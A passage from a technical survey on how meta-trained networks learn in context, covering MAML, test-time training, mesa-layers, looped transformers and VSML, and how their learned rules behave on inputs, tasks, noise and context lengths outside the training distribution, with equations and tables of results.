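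When Cai and Cao skipped the first stage and trained networks only on the second loss, the gradients consistently became infinite or undefined, and smaller learning rates only delayed this. Training with the teacher first therefore made the second stage possible, but nothing in the second loss kept the network close to the teacher.

Cai and Cao's architecture included a code for the number of each step. Without this code, a network that went through both stages of training still performed like gradient descent, probably because it could not identify the latest two estimates to compute a momentum term. Cai and Cao liken the second stage to reinforcement learning after pretraining, but caution that their analysis does not carry over to language models.

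### A gradient step that training cannot remove

MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, fixes the update and leaves the starting point to training. For each task, it takes a gradient step on some of the examples, $D$:

$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(\theta;D).$$

The outer loop then adjusts $\theta$ so that the updated network $\theta'$ does well on the task's other examples. Unlike in-context learning, this method changes the network's weights for every task.

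The designer knows that the update is a gradient step on a stated loss. A small enough step lowers the error on $D$ even if the task is unfamiliar, and the order of the examples has no effect. The step's effect on predictions for other inputs depends on the learned $\theta$. For instance, if a model's only coefficient starts at a learned value of 6 and the value that best fits the data is 2, a step that covers a quarter of the distance gives an estimate of 5. The network also cannot replace the gradient step with a better method, which may be one reason MAML was less accurate than Kirsch and colleagues' plain transformer.

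Test-time training takes similar steps but can start from a network whose pretraining did not anticipate them. Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, analysed a single step for one layer of linear attention. With $n$ examples in the context, the layer predicts $x^\top Wu$, where $u=\sum_i y_ix_i$ and $W$ is the pretrained matrix. A further $k$ labelled examples, with inputs $X_k$ and answers $y_k$, serve to update $W$:

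$$W'=W+2\eta\,X_k^\top\big(y_k-X_kWu\big)\,u^\top .$$

Multiplying both sides by $u$ shows what happens to the estimated coefficients $\hat w=Wu$:

$$\hat w'=\hat w+2\eta\lVert u\rVert^2\,X_k^\top\big(y_k-X_k\hat w\big).$$

For this context, the update amounts to an ordinary gradient step on the $k$ new examples, starting from the layer's in-context estimate.

Suppose there is no noise, and the pretraining tasks used all inputs equally. On a scale where guessing zero scores 1, the error before the step is about $d/(n+d)$, and the best step size lowers it by about

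$$\frac{k}{k+d}\Big(\frac{d}{n+d}\Big)^3 .$$

With 400 inputs and 200 examples in the context, a single step from the pretrained matrix using 100 further examples reduces the error from 0.67 to 0.61. The same step from $W=0$ would leave an error of 0.81. The two starting points do about equally well with 360 further examples, but with 4,000 the error is 0.40 from the pretrained matrix and only 0.12 from zero. Pretraining therefore helps when data are scarce but becomes a disadvantage with more data, because a single step cannot undo all of its influence.

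For tasks that differ from pretraining, Gozeten and colleagues split the initial error into two terms,

$$A=w^{\star\top}(I-nW)^2w^\star,\qquad B=n\lVert w^\star\rVert^2\lVert W\rVert_F^2 .$$

$A$ measures how badly the pretrained matrix suits the new coefficients. $B$ comes from chance variation in the prompt, which the matrix passes on, and $\lVert W\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $W$. One step removes about

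$$\frac{k}{k+d}\cdot\frac{A^2}{A+B},$$

so a larger mismatch leaves more for the step to correct.

In an extreme case, the pretraining tasks used only half of the 400 inputs and the new task depends only on the other half. The pretrained matrix gives no weight to that other half, so $A=1$, and with 200 examples in the context $B$ is about 0.25. Learning in context alone then has an error of 1.25, which is worse than guessing zero. A step of test-time training on 400 further examples lowers the error to about 0.85, but discarding the pretrained weights and taking a single step from a zero matrix would lower it to 0.52.

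Gozeten and colleagues found the same pattern in a GPT-2 network on linear regression with a changed task distribution. Starting from pretrained weights worked better when the update used few examples, and starting from random weights worked better when it used many. They also fine-tuned TabPFN on 1,000 examples from each new dataset. The updated model needed only 200 examples in its context to nearly match the original with 1,000. Each prediction therefore takes less computation, although the update itself used 1,000 labelled examples. The update also moves TabPFN away from the Bayesian rule that its synthetic prior was meant to specify.

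### When training works around the fixed step

A designer can also place the gradient step inside a layer. For each token, the layer computes key, value and query vectors. It updates a small inner network $f$ with a gradient step to bring $f(\text{key})$ closer to the value, then outputs $f(\text{query})$. *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (2026) lists the structure of $f$ and its loss as the designer's two main choices. Outer training determines how tokens become keys, values and queries.

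Such a layer looks like a memory that stores associations and retrieves them. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) tested this description by retraining models with the inner step reversed, so that every update made the stored associations worse. In another version, they replaced the query with the key.

| Version | Text prediction (perplexity, lower is better) | Generating new views of a scene (PSNR, higher is better) | Image classification accuracy |
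|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Reversed step | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Neither change made much difference. To see how this is possible, consider the simplest case, where $f$ is a matrix and its loss is the negative product of $f(\text{key})$ and the value. A gradient step adds $\eta\,v k^\top$ to the matrix, and a reversed step subtracts it. Outer training can compensate for the reversal by learning values with the opposite sign, so that the layer computes the same thing with either step. Liu and colleagues proved more generally that if the last layer of $f$ is linear, the whole procedure is a form of linear attention with learned components.

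They also found that taking more inner steps at test time improved the inner fit but worsened the model's results. This is weaker evidence against the memory description than the results from the retrained models, because the surrounding network had trained with fewer steps and might not have worked well with more. The retrained models could adapt during training. They ran the designer's update exactly as written, yet whether it learned or unlearned the associations hardly affected what the models could do.

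### Layers that solve least squares

Mesa-layers go further than a single gradient step and solve a regression problem completely. In *MesaNet* (2025), von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues built language models from layers that compute, at every token $t$,

$$\Phi_t=\arg\min_\Phi\;\frac12\sum_{i\le t}\zeta_{ti}\lVert v_i-\Phi k_i\rVert^2+\frac12\mathrm{Tr}(\Phi\Lambda\Phi^\top),$$

and output

$$\Phi_tq_t=G_t(H_t+\Lambda)^{-1}q_t,\qquad G_t=\sum_{i\le t}\zeta_{ti}v_ik_i^\top,\quad H_t=\sum_{i\le t}\zeta_{ti}k_ik_i^\top .$$

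Here $k_i$, $v_i$ and $q_t$ are again keys, values and a query, $\Lambda$ is a penalty on large coefficients, and the weights $\zeta_{ti}$ let older tokens count less. If the keys were the inputs of a regression problem, the values were its answers, and all tokens counted equally, this would be the ridge regression of the previous section.

The solution is the best linear fit for any sequence, up to the precision of the solver. The model learns which variables to regress on which, how strongly to penalise coefficients and how quickly to forget. Von Oswald and colleagues relate this to Hubinger and colleagues' discussion of learned optimisers. In a MesaNet, the designer supplies the optimiser, but training still determines the objectives. A full model stacks many such layers with ordinary networks between them, so its overall response to evidence is not ridge regression.

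$G_t$ and $H_t$ stay the same size however long the text is, whereas a transformer's working memory grows. At a billion parameters, MesaNet predicted text as well as a transformer on average, doing better early in a sequence and worse later. On tests that require recalling details from the context, it scored 41.8% against the transformer's 52.3%. It did better at unscrambling words from 100 examples (10.1% against 7.0%) but worse at learning to translate from 50 examples.

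Solving the regression takes extra computation. MesaNet normally uses 30 iterations of the conjugate gradient method, and each takes about as much computation as a layer of linear attention. Stopping once the solution was accurate enough reduced the average to about 9 iterations without hurting performance. An earlier mesa-layer computed its solution one token at a time. With 400 million parameters, it took about ten times as long to train, and its perplexity was 23% higher because it could not learn to discard old information.

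### Repeating one block

A looped transformer applies a block of layers $F$ repeatedly, $h_{t+1}=F(h_t)$. Training determines $F$, but every pass has the same weights, and the designer sets the number of passes. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes such networks as making the link between layers and the steps of a learning algorithm explicit.

In simple problems, each pass through a looped transformer corresponds to one step of the learning algorithm. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that a looped linear transformer trained on regression takes one preconditioned gradient step per pass. The original error bound was worse than the error of a single step without looping, but Huang and colleagues improved it enough to show that two or more passes are better than one when the problem is large. In *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026),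 researchers trained a block that learned one step of the power method, which finds the direction in which data vary most. The error fell exponentially as they repeated the block up to 25 times. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that looped networks also learned the weights for a gradient method on a classification problem, with lower error at 20 passes than at 5.

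The number of passes can influence which rule the network learns. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) studies Huang and colleagues' task with supervision only on the outcome. More passes pushed the network towards general gradient descent and improved its results on other input distributions, even though the loss on the training distribution was already zero.

On other tasks, a looped transformer may not take exactly one step per pass. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained looped transformers to follow eight links along a path through a graph, with a loss only on the final node. A model with eight passes moved one node per pass on some paths and two on others. A model with six passes advanced at irregular speeds. After reaching the correct node, both models stayed there if the loop continued.

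To find out what controlled the speed, the researchers froze the six-pass model and trained a small linear map to adjust the state before one extra pass. One map made the model advance by one node in 99.6% of cases, and another made it advance by two in 98.2%. The same weights can therefore carry out different operations, depending on the state they receive. Supervising the intermediate steps during the model's training changed which operations such a map could produce.

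*Inside the Loop* (2026) found a more regular pattern on a task that involves following links in a permutation. Most models followed about one link per pass when they had enough passes, and several links per pass when they did not. Looping also made the task easier to learn. Networks with separate weights for each layer failed under the same training, even though they had eight times as many parameters. They succeeded only with a lower learning rate or with supervision of their intermediate layers.

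The restriction is a disadvantage in regression because separate layers can take steps of different sizes, as in the GD++ networks of the previous section. Even with the best fixed step size, a loop that takes one plain gradient step per pass would need about 230 passes to reduce the error to 1% when the input variances differ by a factor of 100.

### Sharing one rule across all connections

VSML shares weights between connections as well as over time. It replaces each weight of a small network with a tiny recurrent network. These recurrent networks all use the same meta-trained parameters, but each has its own memory, which takes the place of the original weight. They pass signals forward to make a prediction and backward to convey the error, and their memories change as examples arrive.

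Since every connection follows the same rule, the rule cannot depend on the order of the inputs. If the pixels in every image of a dataset were reordered in the same way, VSML would learn equally well, apart from chance differences in the starting memories. The same units also work with a different number of inputs or classes. Kirsch and colleagues' plain transformer had a fixed input size and had to learn a similar invariance from thousands of randomly transformed tasks.

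Training still determines what each unit does with its signals, and the result may be something like gradient descent or a different way of learning. VSML outperformed the plain transformer on real images, but a rule that treats all inputs alike cannot build in the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to be related, which would help if every task used ordinary images. The symmetry also allows many rules, including one that ignores the examples.

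## What learned rules do outside the meta-training distribution

Building part of an algorithm into a network determines what that part does on every input, but training shapes the rest only on the contexts it covers. Linear regression is again a convenient test case for behavior outside those contexts, because least squares gives an answer for any prompt. On an unfamiliar prompt, a trained network might still give the least-squares answer, treat the new task as if it came from the training distribution, or produce an output that matches neither the formula nor any training task.

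The table lists the main ways a test can differ from training, with an example of each for a network trained on noiseless linear functions.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Input distribution | The inputs have variance 4 instead of 1 |
| Task parameters | The coefficients point in a direction that training never used |
| Noise | The answers contain random errors |
| Function class | The answers follow a quadratic function |
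| Context length | The prompt holds 1,000 examples instead of 20 |

### Inputs with a different spread

The trained layer of linear attention from the regression section multiplies the average of $y_ix_i$ by a number stored in its weights. With a single input of variance 1 and long training prompts, that number is close to 1. Suppose the true slope is 3, so that $y_ix_i=3x_i^2$. For inputs of variance 1, the average is about 3, and the network's estimate is right. For inputs of variance 4, the average is about 12, so the network estimates a slope of 12. Least squares divides the average of $y_ix_i$ by the average of $x_i^2$ in the prompt, which is now about 4, and still gets 3. Adding examples to the prompt only brings the network's estimate closer to 12.

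When the inputs have variance $s$, the network estimates the slope as $s$ times its true value. Its squared error, relative to that of guessing zero, is $(1-s)^2$. The network therefore has a lower error than guessing zero when $s$ is between 0 and 2, but at $s=4$ its error is nine times as large.

A single-layer network can't fit every input covariance, even when it is trained on varied ones. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves that gradient flow still reaches a global minimum when every training prompt has its own input covariance, but for a single layer this minimum is a compromise between the covariances. For example, if half the prompts have inputs of variance 1 and half have variance 4, the best stored number for long prompts is 17/65, or about 0.26. The network then gets the slope nearly right at variance 4 but estimates only about a quarter of it at variance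 1.

Deeper networks do much better. Garg and colleagues multiplied either the inputs or the coefficients of their test problems by a constant and measured the error of their 12-layer transformer after 40 examples.

| Multiplied by | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 0.0012 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 | 0.0278 |
| Inputs | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.0006 | 0.043 | 0.58 |

The transformer handles doubled inputs, which have a variance of 4, far better than the single layer does, but it still makes large errors when the inputs are three times too large or too small. It handles larger coefficients better, and linear attention may help explain why. Linear attention's prediction is a weighted sum of the answers, so tripling every answer triples the prediction. A full transformer doesn't have this property exactly, but it seems to have learned something close to it.

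Least squares remains the ideal rule when the inputs are rescaled, because normally distributed inputs can in principle have any size. The transformer departs from least squares on these prompts because training almost never included inputs of such sizes. The squared length of a 20-dimensional training input averages 20, and tripling the inputs raises this average to 180.

Changing the shape of the input distribution had mixed effects. When the inputs came from a random 10-dimensional subspace, the transformer's error was 0.036 after 10 examples and 0.0014 after 20, close to that of least squares. In another test, the input variances fell off as $1/i^2$, from about 12.5 in the widest direction to 0.03 in the narrowest. The transformer matched least squares for the first 10 examples, but then its error stopped falling.

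Garg and colleagues also tested queries drawn differently from the examples. In one test, they gave each coordinate the same sign in every example, so the query usually lay in a different region of the input space. The error after 40 examples rose only to 0.004, whereas a method that averages the answers of nearby examples did much worse. When the query was perpendicular to every example, the examples held no information about its answer, and the transformer correctly predicted a value near zero.

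Several design changes make a network less sensitive to its input distribution. In most of these tests, larger transformers had considerably lower errors, even where their errors on ordinary prompts were only slightly lower. Varied training inputs can also help a network with enough layers to use them. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) drew the variances of eight inputs uniformly between 0 and 2 for each training prompt, instead of fixing them at 1, and reports that this improved transformers' handling of changed inputs. One test used a variance of 4 in every direction, twice the training maximum. Kirsch and colleagues also trained their image classifiers on randomly transformed inputs, and those classifiers carried over from digits to clothing and Japanese characters.

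Repeating a gradient step also helps. With inputs of variance 4, the network of Huang and colleagues can overshoot on its first step and correct the error on later ones, while the single layer takes only one step and can't correct it. A mesa-layer that receives the inputs and answers as its keys and values avoids the problem entirely.

### When attention misses the matching example

Softmax attention can fail on new inputs even when the right answer is in the prompt. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, studied a one-layer network whose training inputs come from a fixed set of $K$ perpendicular vectors of length 1, called features. Each prompt uses new random coefficients and contains every feature equally often. The network only has to find the examples with the same feature as the query and copy their answer. At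 test time, the inputs come from a different set of $K$ perpendicular features, but the distribution of tasks stays the same.

They derived the trained network's attention scores exactly. For an example with feature $u$ and a query with feature $u'$, the score is proportional to

$$u^\top P u'-(u^\top\bar v)(u'^\top\bar v),$$

where $P$ projects onto the space that the training features span, and $\bar v$ is their average, rescaled to length 1. If the new features are perpendicular to all the old ones, every score is zero. The network then gives all the examples equal weight and does no better than random guessing.

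The same can happen when the test features lie in the span of the training features. Suppose the training features are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the test features are those vectors rotated by 45 degrees, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$. If the query is the first test feature, which equals $\bar v$, its score with an identical example is $1-1=0$, and its score with the other feature is also 0. The network therefore averages the answers for both features, although half the examples match the query exactly.

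This gap arises because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the output of softmax. All the training features have the same component along $\bar v$, so any use of that component adds the same amount to every score, and the network can't learn to use it from the training loss. A rule that copied the answer of the most similar example would have been right on both test features.

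Small changes to the features do little harm. For larger ones, a developer can fine-tune the network on the new features, but this also affects its performance on the old ones. Deng and colleagues simulated this with two features, rotating one and leaving the other unchanged. Fine-tuning hurt performance on the original features when the rotated feature had almost reversed direction, but improved it when the old and new versions were more alike or only slightly opposed. They found similar patterns in BERT, an older language model, but tested it as an ordinary text classifier, so those results are weak evidence about learning from examples in a prompt.

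### Coefficients in new directions

Least squares treats all coefficients alike, so a change in the task parameters would not affect a network that had learned it. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* by changing the direction of the coefficient vectors. The training tasks had $d=20$ inputs, but their coefficient vectors came from a subspace with only $r=5$ dimensions. The test vectors came from another five-dimensional subspace, at an angle $\theta$ to the first.

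For one layer of linear attention, the stored matrix turns into a projection onto the training subspace as prompts get longer. The network keeps the part of the new coefficients that lies inside this subspace and discards the rest. With unlimited examples, its expected squared error is

$$r\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Without noise, the error is 1.25 at 30 degrees, 3.75 at 60 degrees and 5 at 90 degrees, which is the error of guessing zero.

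The result changes if half the training tasks come from one subspace and half from a second subspace perpendicular to it. The stored matrix then projects onto the ten-dimensional space that the two subspaces span. Kwon and colleagues proved that the network can handle test subspaces at every angle between the two, from 0 to 90 degrees, although such tasks have zero probability in training. In two dimensions, a network trained only on coefficients of the forms $(a,0)$ and $(0,b)$ would also learn $(1,1)$. The result extends to $K$ subspaces and to mixtures of them, but the network still fails on coefficients outside their combined span.

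Covering more directions takes longer prompts. To bring the expected error within $\delta$ of the noise, it is enough for training prompts to have more than

$$\big(K(r+\sigma^2)+1\big)\Big(\frac r\delta-1\Big)$$

examples, as long as the test prompts are no shorter. Without noise, and with $\delta=0.5$, which is a tenth of the error from guessing zero, this gives 99 examples for two subspaces and 189 for four.

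The Bayesian rule for the same training tasks would not generalize to tasks where both coefficients are nonzero. Suppose the answers are noisy and every training task has the form $(a,0)$ or $(0,b)$. Given a long prompt with true coefficients $(1,1)$, the ideal Bayesian predictor assigns probability $p$ to the first form and $1-p$ to the second, so it estimates $(p,1-p)$, which can never equal $(1,1)$. The Bayesian rule and the single layer's rule both fit the training tasks almost perfectly when prompts are long, so the loss barely distinguishes between them, but they give different predictions on every task that mixes the two forms. The single layer gets these tasks right because it cannot represent the choice between the two forms, so it adds both parts.

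Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern in a six-layer GPT-2 network trained on noiseless prompts of 150 examples. The network handled every angle between two subspaces when trained on both, but when it was trained on only one, its error on long prompts matched $r\sin^2\theta$.

The second result is surprising because least squares would recover any coefficients exactly from 150 noiseless examples with 20 inputs. The ideal rule for the training distribution would too, because the training coefficients also varied slightly, with a variance of $10^{-5}$, in the 15 directions outside the subspace. But ignoring those directions raises the training loss by only 0.00015, compared with a loss of 5 for guessing zero. As with the coin that landed heads 90 times, training put almost no pressure on the network to learn what the ideal rule does in a rare case. The network followed a simplified version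 of the training prior, in which the coefficients did not vary outside the subspace.

### Does more varied training always help?

Real changes are often less extreme, with the test tasks using the same directions as the training tasks but in different proportions. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived the exact error of a simplified linear attention layer for this case, in the limit of many inputs. Let $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$ be the covariance matrices of the coefficients in training and at test. The error is the sum of two terms. One depends on the test tasks only through their total variance. The other is

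$$e_{\text{misalign}}=\frac1d\,\mathrm{tr}\big(C_{\text{test}}\,\mathcal K\big),$$

where the matrix $\mathcal K$ depends on the training tasks, their number, the number of training prompts, the length of the prompts and the noise.

$\mathcal K$ works like a price list. It gives the error that each unit of test variance adds in each direction, and the price is highest where the training tasks varied least. With unlimited training tasks and prompts, the price of a direction with training variance $c$ reduces to

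$$\Big(\frac{\sigma}{c+\sigma}\Big)^2,\qquad \sigma=\frac{\rho+\bar c}{\alpha}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the noise variance, $\bar c$ is the average training variance over all directions, and $\alpha$ is the number of examples per input dimension. The symbol $\sigma$ now stands for an effective noise level, which also includes the uncertainty from having few examples. The table uses $\rho=0.01$ and $\bar c=1$.

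| Training variance in the direction | Price with $\alpha=2$ | Price with $\alpha=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Longer prompts therefore make up for a direction being rare in training, but not for it being absent. This agrees with the subspace result, where unlimited examples could not recover the missing part of the coefficients.

Letey and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and found a rank correlation of 0.99 between $e_{\text{misalign}}$ and the transformer's errors on different test distributions. A simpler measure, the trace of $C_{\text{test}}C_{\text{train}}^{-1}$, had a rank correlation of 0.96, so most of the predictive power comes from knowing which directions were weak in training. A rank correlation also doesn't show that $e_{\text{misalign}}$ predicts the size of the errors.

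In the theory, adding more distinct training tasks from the same distribution steadily lowered the error on test tasks that resembled them. On test tasks concentrated in directions that were weak in training, the error could fall and then rise, or rise throughout. A likely reason is that a network that uses more directions also passes on more of the random variation in the prompt, so using more directions is worthwhile only if the test tasks vary in them.

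Training on the test distribution doesn't always give the lowest test error. When there were few distinct training tasks, test error was lower if the training distribution concentrated more of its variance in the strongest directions than the test distribution did. Too much concentration raised the error, and the benefit shrank as the number of tasks grew. These results concern variety within one distribution, whereas Kwon and colleagues changed the distribution itself by training on a second subspace, which added missing directions.

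Some designed rules, such as the UCB bandit algorithm, are meant to ignore such proportions altogether.

### Noisier answers

Garg and colleagues also tested their transformer on examples with noisy answers, although it had trained only on exact ones. The ideal method for noisy data is ridge regression, but the transformer closely followed ordinary least squares. With exactly 20 examples and 20 coefficients, least squares fits the noise perfectly and its coefficients can become very large. Its error therefore peaks near 20 examples and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent, and the transformer's error had the same peak.

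In this case the network gave poor answers because it kept using the rule from training after the condition had changed. A designer who wants the network to allow for noise has to include noise in training, as Bai and colleagues did by mixing several noise levels.

### Functions of a new kind

When the new task belongs to a different class of functions, the training formula may not provide a correct answer. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on functions computed by small random neural networks with 20 inputs and 100 hidden units, then tested it on linear functions. They compared it with a small network of the same kind, fitted by gradient descent to the examples in the prompt.

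| Examples | Transformer | Fitted neural network | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0 |

The transformer learned the linear functions, but it did not exploit their simplicity and was about as slow as a learner that assumes the target function is a neural network.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, found the same tendency more widely. They trained three GPT-2 networks, one on linear functions of 20 inputs, one on weighted sums of the squared inputs, and one on small neural networks, then tested each on the other two function classes. For comparison, they used gradient descent to fit a model from each network's training class to the same examples. With enough examples, the transformer's error closely approached that of the fitted model. For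 instance, the transformer trained on linear functions fitted a quadratic function as if it were linear. For both this transformer and the one trained on squared inputs, error also peaked at 20 examples, as it would for a linear fit if the mismatch acted as noise.

Wang and colleagues trained a fourth network on all three classes and tested it on functions from four new ones: square roots, cubes, sums of linear and quadratic functions, and neural networks with a different activation function. On each new class, it did about as well as the best of the three specialised networks, which was always the one trained on neural networks. A Bayesian rule would behave the same way if the true task were missing from its prior, because its posterior would move towards the training tasks that fit best.

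They worked out the details for a mixture of linear task families. When the prompt arrives, the ratio between the weights of two families $a$ and $b$ changes from $\pi_a/\pi_b$ to

$$\frac{\tilde\pi_a}{\tilde\pi_b}=\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}\,e^{\Psi_\mu+\Psi_w}.$$

The term $\Psi_\mu$ is positive if the inputs in the prompt resemble those of family $a$ more than those of $b$. Under mild conditions, $\Psi_w$ is positive or zero if the typical function of $a$ has a lower error on the examples. Unfamiliar inputs can therefore draw the network towards a family whose functions fit badly, though this influence levels off as the prompt gets longer. The numerical checks used the formula for the ideal predictor instead of a trained transformer, so they test the mathematics but don't show that real networks behave this way.

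### When no training class fits

A network can also produce predictions that no training function would explain. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on mixtures of function classes, with about a billion prompts per run. One mixture combined linear functions that had 20 nonzero coefficients with ones that had 2. Given 16 examples, the transformer did about as well on each class as a transformer trained on that class alone. On functions with around four nonzero coefficients, its predictions lay between those of the two specialised transformers, and it did as well as the better of them.

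Yadlowsky and colleagues tested whether transformers can combine the classes of function they have learned, using straight lines and cosine waves of a single input. A transformer trained on both predicted well for either one. Given a weighted sum of a line and a wave, it predicted reasonably when one component dominated, but its predictions became erratic and did not follow the examples when both contributed substantially. A transformer trained only on lines came close to the best-fitting line, staying within the class it had learned.

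They also varied the frequency of the waves. Training frequencies averaged 1, and values below 0.01 or above 5 had a combined probability of less than one in ten million, so at most about 100 prompts in the whole run had such frequencies. The transformer still did well on fairly rare frequencies, but its predictions broke down at frequencies that almost never appeared in training.

Bayes' rule also gives no ideal prediction for a sum of a line and a wave if the answers contain no noise, because such a sum has zero probability under the training distribution. The same was true of the coins that had two heads or two tails. A designer who wants sensible predictions for these sums has to add them, or some noise, to the training tasks. But noise alone may not be enough, because Yadlowsky and colleagues report similar results when they trained with noisy answers.

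Kwon and colleagues got a different result when they trained a GPT-2 network on multiples of three fixed waves, $\cos(\pi x)$, $\cos(2\pi x)$ and $\cos(3\pi x)$, with only one wave in each prompt. The network had negligible error on weighted sums of all three. When trained on the first wave alone, it failed on the other two. Hermite polynomials, another standard family of functions, gave the same pattern.

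The two results are compatible. With three fixed waves, every task is a linear regression with three known inputs, and a network can learn their coefficients separately and add the results. In the other experiment, the frequency varied from prompt to prompt, so the network had to infer it from the examples, and a method that works for a pure wave can fail when a line is added to the wave. Combining familiar parts seems to work when the training tasks share a fixed set of components, but so far there is only weak evidence that it works more broadly.

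### New labels for familiar rules

Language models can classify text with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", which looks like learning a new task. Wang and colleagues built an artificial version of this task to find out what the ability requires. In each prompt, a hidden linear function assigned every input to a class, and a random offset determined which token stood for each class. With about 50 examples in the prompt, the correct label for the query had almost always appeared, so the network could find an example of the same class and copy its label.

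Three GPT-2 networks were trained with offsets from 100 up to 200, 1,000 or 2,000. Only the network with the widest training range did well on offsets between 3,000 and 3,100, whose labels none of the networks had trained on. The variety of labels in its training had taught it to copy any label. This fits the success of symbol tuning, which also used a wide variety of labels.

The next experiment kept the labels but replaced the hidden linear function with a quadratic one. All three networks failed, and training on the widest range of labels gave no advantage. The correct label was still in the prompt, but the networks could not tell which examples belonged to the same class as the query. A model's success with unfamiliar labels is therefore weak evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar rule.

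Tests on existing language models support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on sorting words into ten classes according to a random linear function of its internal word vectors. It scored close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better when the same words and labels recurred, so that it could copy the answer. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Llama represents each word by 4,096 numbers, and any learner would need many examples to fit a function of so many inputs. As a check, Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-2 network on the classification task, and it then performed well.

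In another test, each example gave a simple question, such as what the opposite of a word is, and the answer spelled backwards. Llama reversed the word in the question more often than it reversed the answer. Simply reversing a word is probably the more common task in its training text, so the model seems to have done a familiar task that resembled the examples instead of the one that matched them.

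### Longer contexts

A designer usually expects more examples to improve predictions, even beyond the length used in training. The single layer of linear attention shows why the improvement can stop. With $d$ inputs of variance 1 and $n$ examples per training prompt, its stored multiplier is $a=n/(n+d+1)$. On a noiseless test prompt with $m$ examples, its error is

$$(1-a)^2+a^2\,\frac{d+1}{m},$$

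again on a scale where guessing zero scores 1. Only the second term shrinks as the prompt grows. The table gives the error for 20 inputs.

| Examples at test | Trained on 20 examples | Trained on 1,000 examples | Trained on the test length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 200 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The network trained on short prompts keeps shrinking its estimates, while the one trained on long prompts gives too much weight to the examples in a short prompt. Least squares would make no error in any of these rows.

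The formula assumes that the layer averages over the examples in the test prompt. If the layer instead summed them and divided by the training length, doubling the prompt length would roughly double the estimated coefficients. Kwon and colleagues divide by the test length, and their guarantee for two subspaces covers any test prompt at least as long as the training prompts. However, the guarantee is only that the error stays below a fixed bound, which depends on the length of the training prompts.

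There is much less evidence about how full transformers handle inputs longer than those in training. Garg and colleagues trained on prompts of up to 41 examples and report errors for up to 40, and Kwon and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments used 150 examples in both training and testing. Mikulik and colleagues' agents kept matching the optimal ones beyond their training length, but they were recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step. Ma and colleagues' bandit student, a transformer, got much worse on histories longer than those in its training, probably because its vectors for the later positions were untrained.

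Occasional long contexts in training may not be enough either. Hülskamp and colleagues tested two networks on large tables, and the one trained mostly on small tables departed further from the Bayesian reference.
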